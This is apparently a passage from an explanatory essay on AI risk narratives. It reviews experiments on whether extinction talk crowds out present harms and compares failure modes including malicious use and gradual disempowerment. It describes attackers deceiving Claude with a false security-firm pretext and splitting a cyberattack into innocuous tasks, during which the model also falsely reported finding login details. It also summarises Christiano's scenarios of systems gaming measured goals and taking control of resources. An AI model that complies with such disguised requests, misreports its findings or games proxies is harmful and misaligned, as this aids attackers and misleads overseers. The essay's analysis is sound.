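Neither skluug nor Yglesias tested whether the comparison persuades anyone, and Yglesias isn't sure how much public awareness matters. The effect probably depends on the audience. Someone who loves the films may become curious, while an engineer or civil servant may stop listening.

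### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the third complaint in three online experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 in the US, the second had 3,000 split evenly between the US and the UK, and the third had 4,800 in the US.

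Participants read five headlines with short introductions about either the catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits of AI, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated statements about AI. Depending on the experiment, they rated whether AI could cause an outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how significant it would be.

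The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it, raising their ratings of AI's capability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If talk of extinction distracts people from immediate harms, their ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings differed from the control group's. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of tests. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

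| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Difference | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, 1 to 5 | First | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability, 1 to 5 | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability, 1 to 10 | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

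Only one of the seven differences suggests distraction. The drop of 0.42 in the second experiment just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, so it deserved attention, but it didn't recur in the third. A calculation from the third experiment's reported figures makes a drop of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. Participants in that experiment also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they read.

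One reason may be that worries about AI tend to go together. Clearer Thinking asked people about 16 concerns and found that a single underlying factor accounted for about half the variation in their answers, so someone who worries about losing work to AI is more likely to worry about its other effects too. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* draws the same conclusion from Hoes and Gilardi's results.

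Participants in the experiments read only five headlines and answered straight afterwards, which is very different from seeing ten years of coverage. The researchers also tested only words, so we can infer little from the results about the robot picture. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes herself claims only that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones.

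The complaint may also be more about institutions than individuals. A person can worry about two things at once, but if a parliamentary committee has time for ten hearings on AI and spends four on extinction, it has only six left for other AI issues. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that Hoes and Gilardi's finding leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can make already documented harms less visible.

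This version of the complaint needs evidence too. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) analyzes the claim that talk of existential risk distracts by increasing hype and investment. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused the investment, which then increased concern about existential risk. Even if the talk did increase hype, someone would still have to show that the hype took attention away from present harms. Talk of extinction might instead make AI seem important enough for the committee to hold fifteen hearings, for example.

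### When a person supplies the malice

The picture of the robot villain and Tegmark's correction are both about what the machine wants, but other failures don't depend on that. The table shows, for each failure, whether making an AI reliably do what its user wants would prevent the harm.

| Failure | Who wants the harm? | Would a reliably obedient AI prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Robot villain | The machine | Yes |
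| Indifferent superintelligence | Nobody, or the machine as a means to something else | Mostly |
| Malicious use | A person | No, it would help that person |
| Gradual loss of control | Nobody | Not by itself |

In November 2025, Anthropic reported a case of malicious use. It said a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had got into a small number of them. People chose the targets, told Claude it worked for a security firm doing legitimate tests, and divided the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. Claude also made mistakes, such as claiming to have found login details that didn't work.

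This reverses Tegmark's scenario, in which people unwittingly help an AI. Here people had the plan, and the AI helped without being told the purpose. In both cases, each step looked innocent to whoever carried it out. Anthropic was describing the misuse of its own product, and outsiders couldn't check most of the details, but the July break-ins make it easy to believe that a model has the skill.

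The slogan "competence, not malevolence" is true of Claude in this case, but it obscures nearly everything that matters, because Claude supplied its competence to users with ill intent. The spies may not have been malevolent in the strict sense, since they presumably wanted information rather than suffering. But some people do want to kill as many others as they can, and a lack of skill usually stops them. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, also tried to make biological weapons and failed, despite having money and trained scientists.

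A system that supplies the missing skill could make such people much more dangerous even if their number stayed the same. Suppose that one person in 10,000 would commit mass murder if they could, and that one in 10,000 has the ability. If the two are unrelated, about 80 people in a world of 8 billion have both. If AI raised the share with the ability to one in 100, that number would rise to 8,000. These figures are invented to show why human malice matters more as machines become more competent. The trial in which AI gave beginners little help in a laboratory suggests that the actual increase in biology was small in mid-2025.

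Making AI do what its users want doesn't prevent deliberate misuse, because a malicious user relies on the system to obey. The system has to refuse some requests, its developer has to watch for people who disguise them, and somebody has to keep the most dangerous abilities away from most users. But a system that overrules its users needs some standard of its own, and that standard could be wrong. Refusal also doesn't help if the person with bad intentions runs the company or government that controls the system.

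### Losing control with nobody plotting

People could also lose control without a malicious person or a scheming machine. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described one way this could happen in his 2019 essay "What Failure Looks Like". Training by trial and error works best for goals that are easy to measure. For example, it is easier to train a system to reduce reported crimes than to make people safe, and easier to train it to convince people than to help them find out what is true.

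As in the example of the town, results on both kinds of goal improve together at first, but better systems find ways to improve only the measured results, for example by discouraging victims from reporting crimes. People notice some of these problems and fix them, but the fixes rely on measurements too. Eventually, without any single day when things clearly went wrong, the systems that run companies and governments become too complicated for anybody to correct.

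Christiano's essay also has a second, more violent scenario, in which systems that seek influence take over when something else breaks down. skluug notes that a Vox article, with a headline denying that AI disaster would look like *The Terminator*, took "influence" to mean persuasion. Christiano replied that he had meant control of resources in general, including the military, and that this part of the essay "really is more like Terminator". So Christiano, who gave the best-known account of failure without a villain, thought both kinds of failure were possible.

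Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in their 2025 paper "Gradual Disempowerment" that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. A company needs workers and customers, and a state needs taxpayers and soldiers, so people can put pressure on both by leaving, striking or refusing to fight. If AI does this work more cheaply, the pressure weakens, even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asks. Nobody has to intend this, because a company that kept its human staff might lose to a competitor that replaced its staff with AI.

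Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxing people's work. If half of all workers went on strike, it would lose 40% of its revenue and would have to negotiate. If automation cut that share to 10%, the same strike would cost it only 5%. People would still have the vote, but governments that can ignore their citizens are less likely to keep elections fair, as some oil-funded states have shown. The economy and politics can also affect each other, since a company that no longer needs workers can spend its money on changing the law.

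One objection is that people would notice and use their own obedient AI systems to stop it. Narayanan and Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, expect people and institutions to have time to adapt. Kulveit and colleagues can answer that noticing a problem isn't enough when anyone who acts alone loses out, as the history of arms races and pollution shows. But countries have sometimes agreed to limit both, so the argument identifies a pressure that people may still resist.

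This kind of failure also makes present harms less distinct from future catastrophe. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that social and political damage from existing AI could make other existential risks worse. If so, researchers who study how governments use AI to decide welfare claims and those who study the loss of human control may be looking at different stages of the same process.

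The public may understand this better than the robot pictures suggest. In Cave and colleagues' survey, 62% disagreed that they could influence how AI develops, and one person asked, "Who is going to ask me?" These answers fit a fear of losing influence to companies and governments at least as well as a fear of Skynet. But many people felt ignored long before AI, so the answers aren't evidence that gradual disempowerment is happening. It would be better to track how much of a government's revenue depends on human work, how many official decisions a person can still overturn, and whether people succeed when they try.
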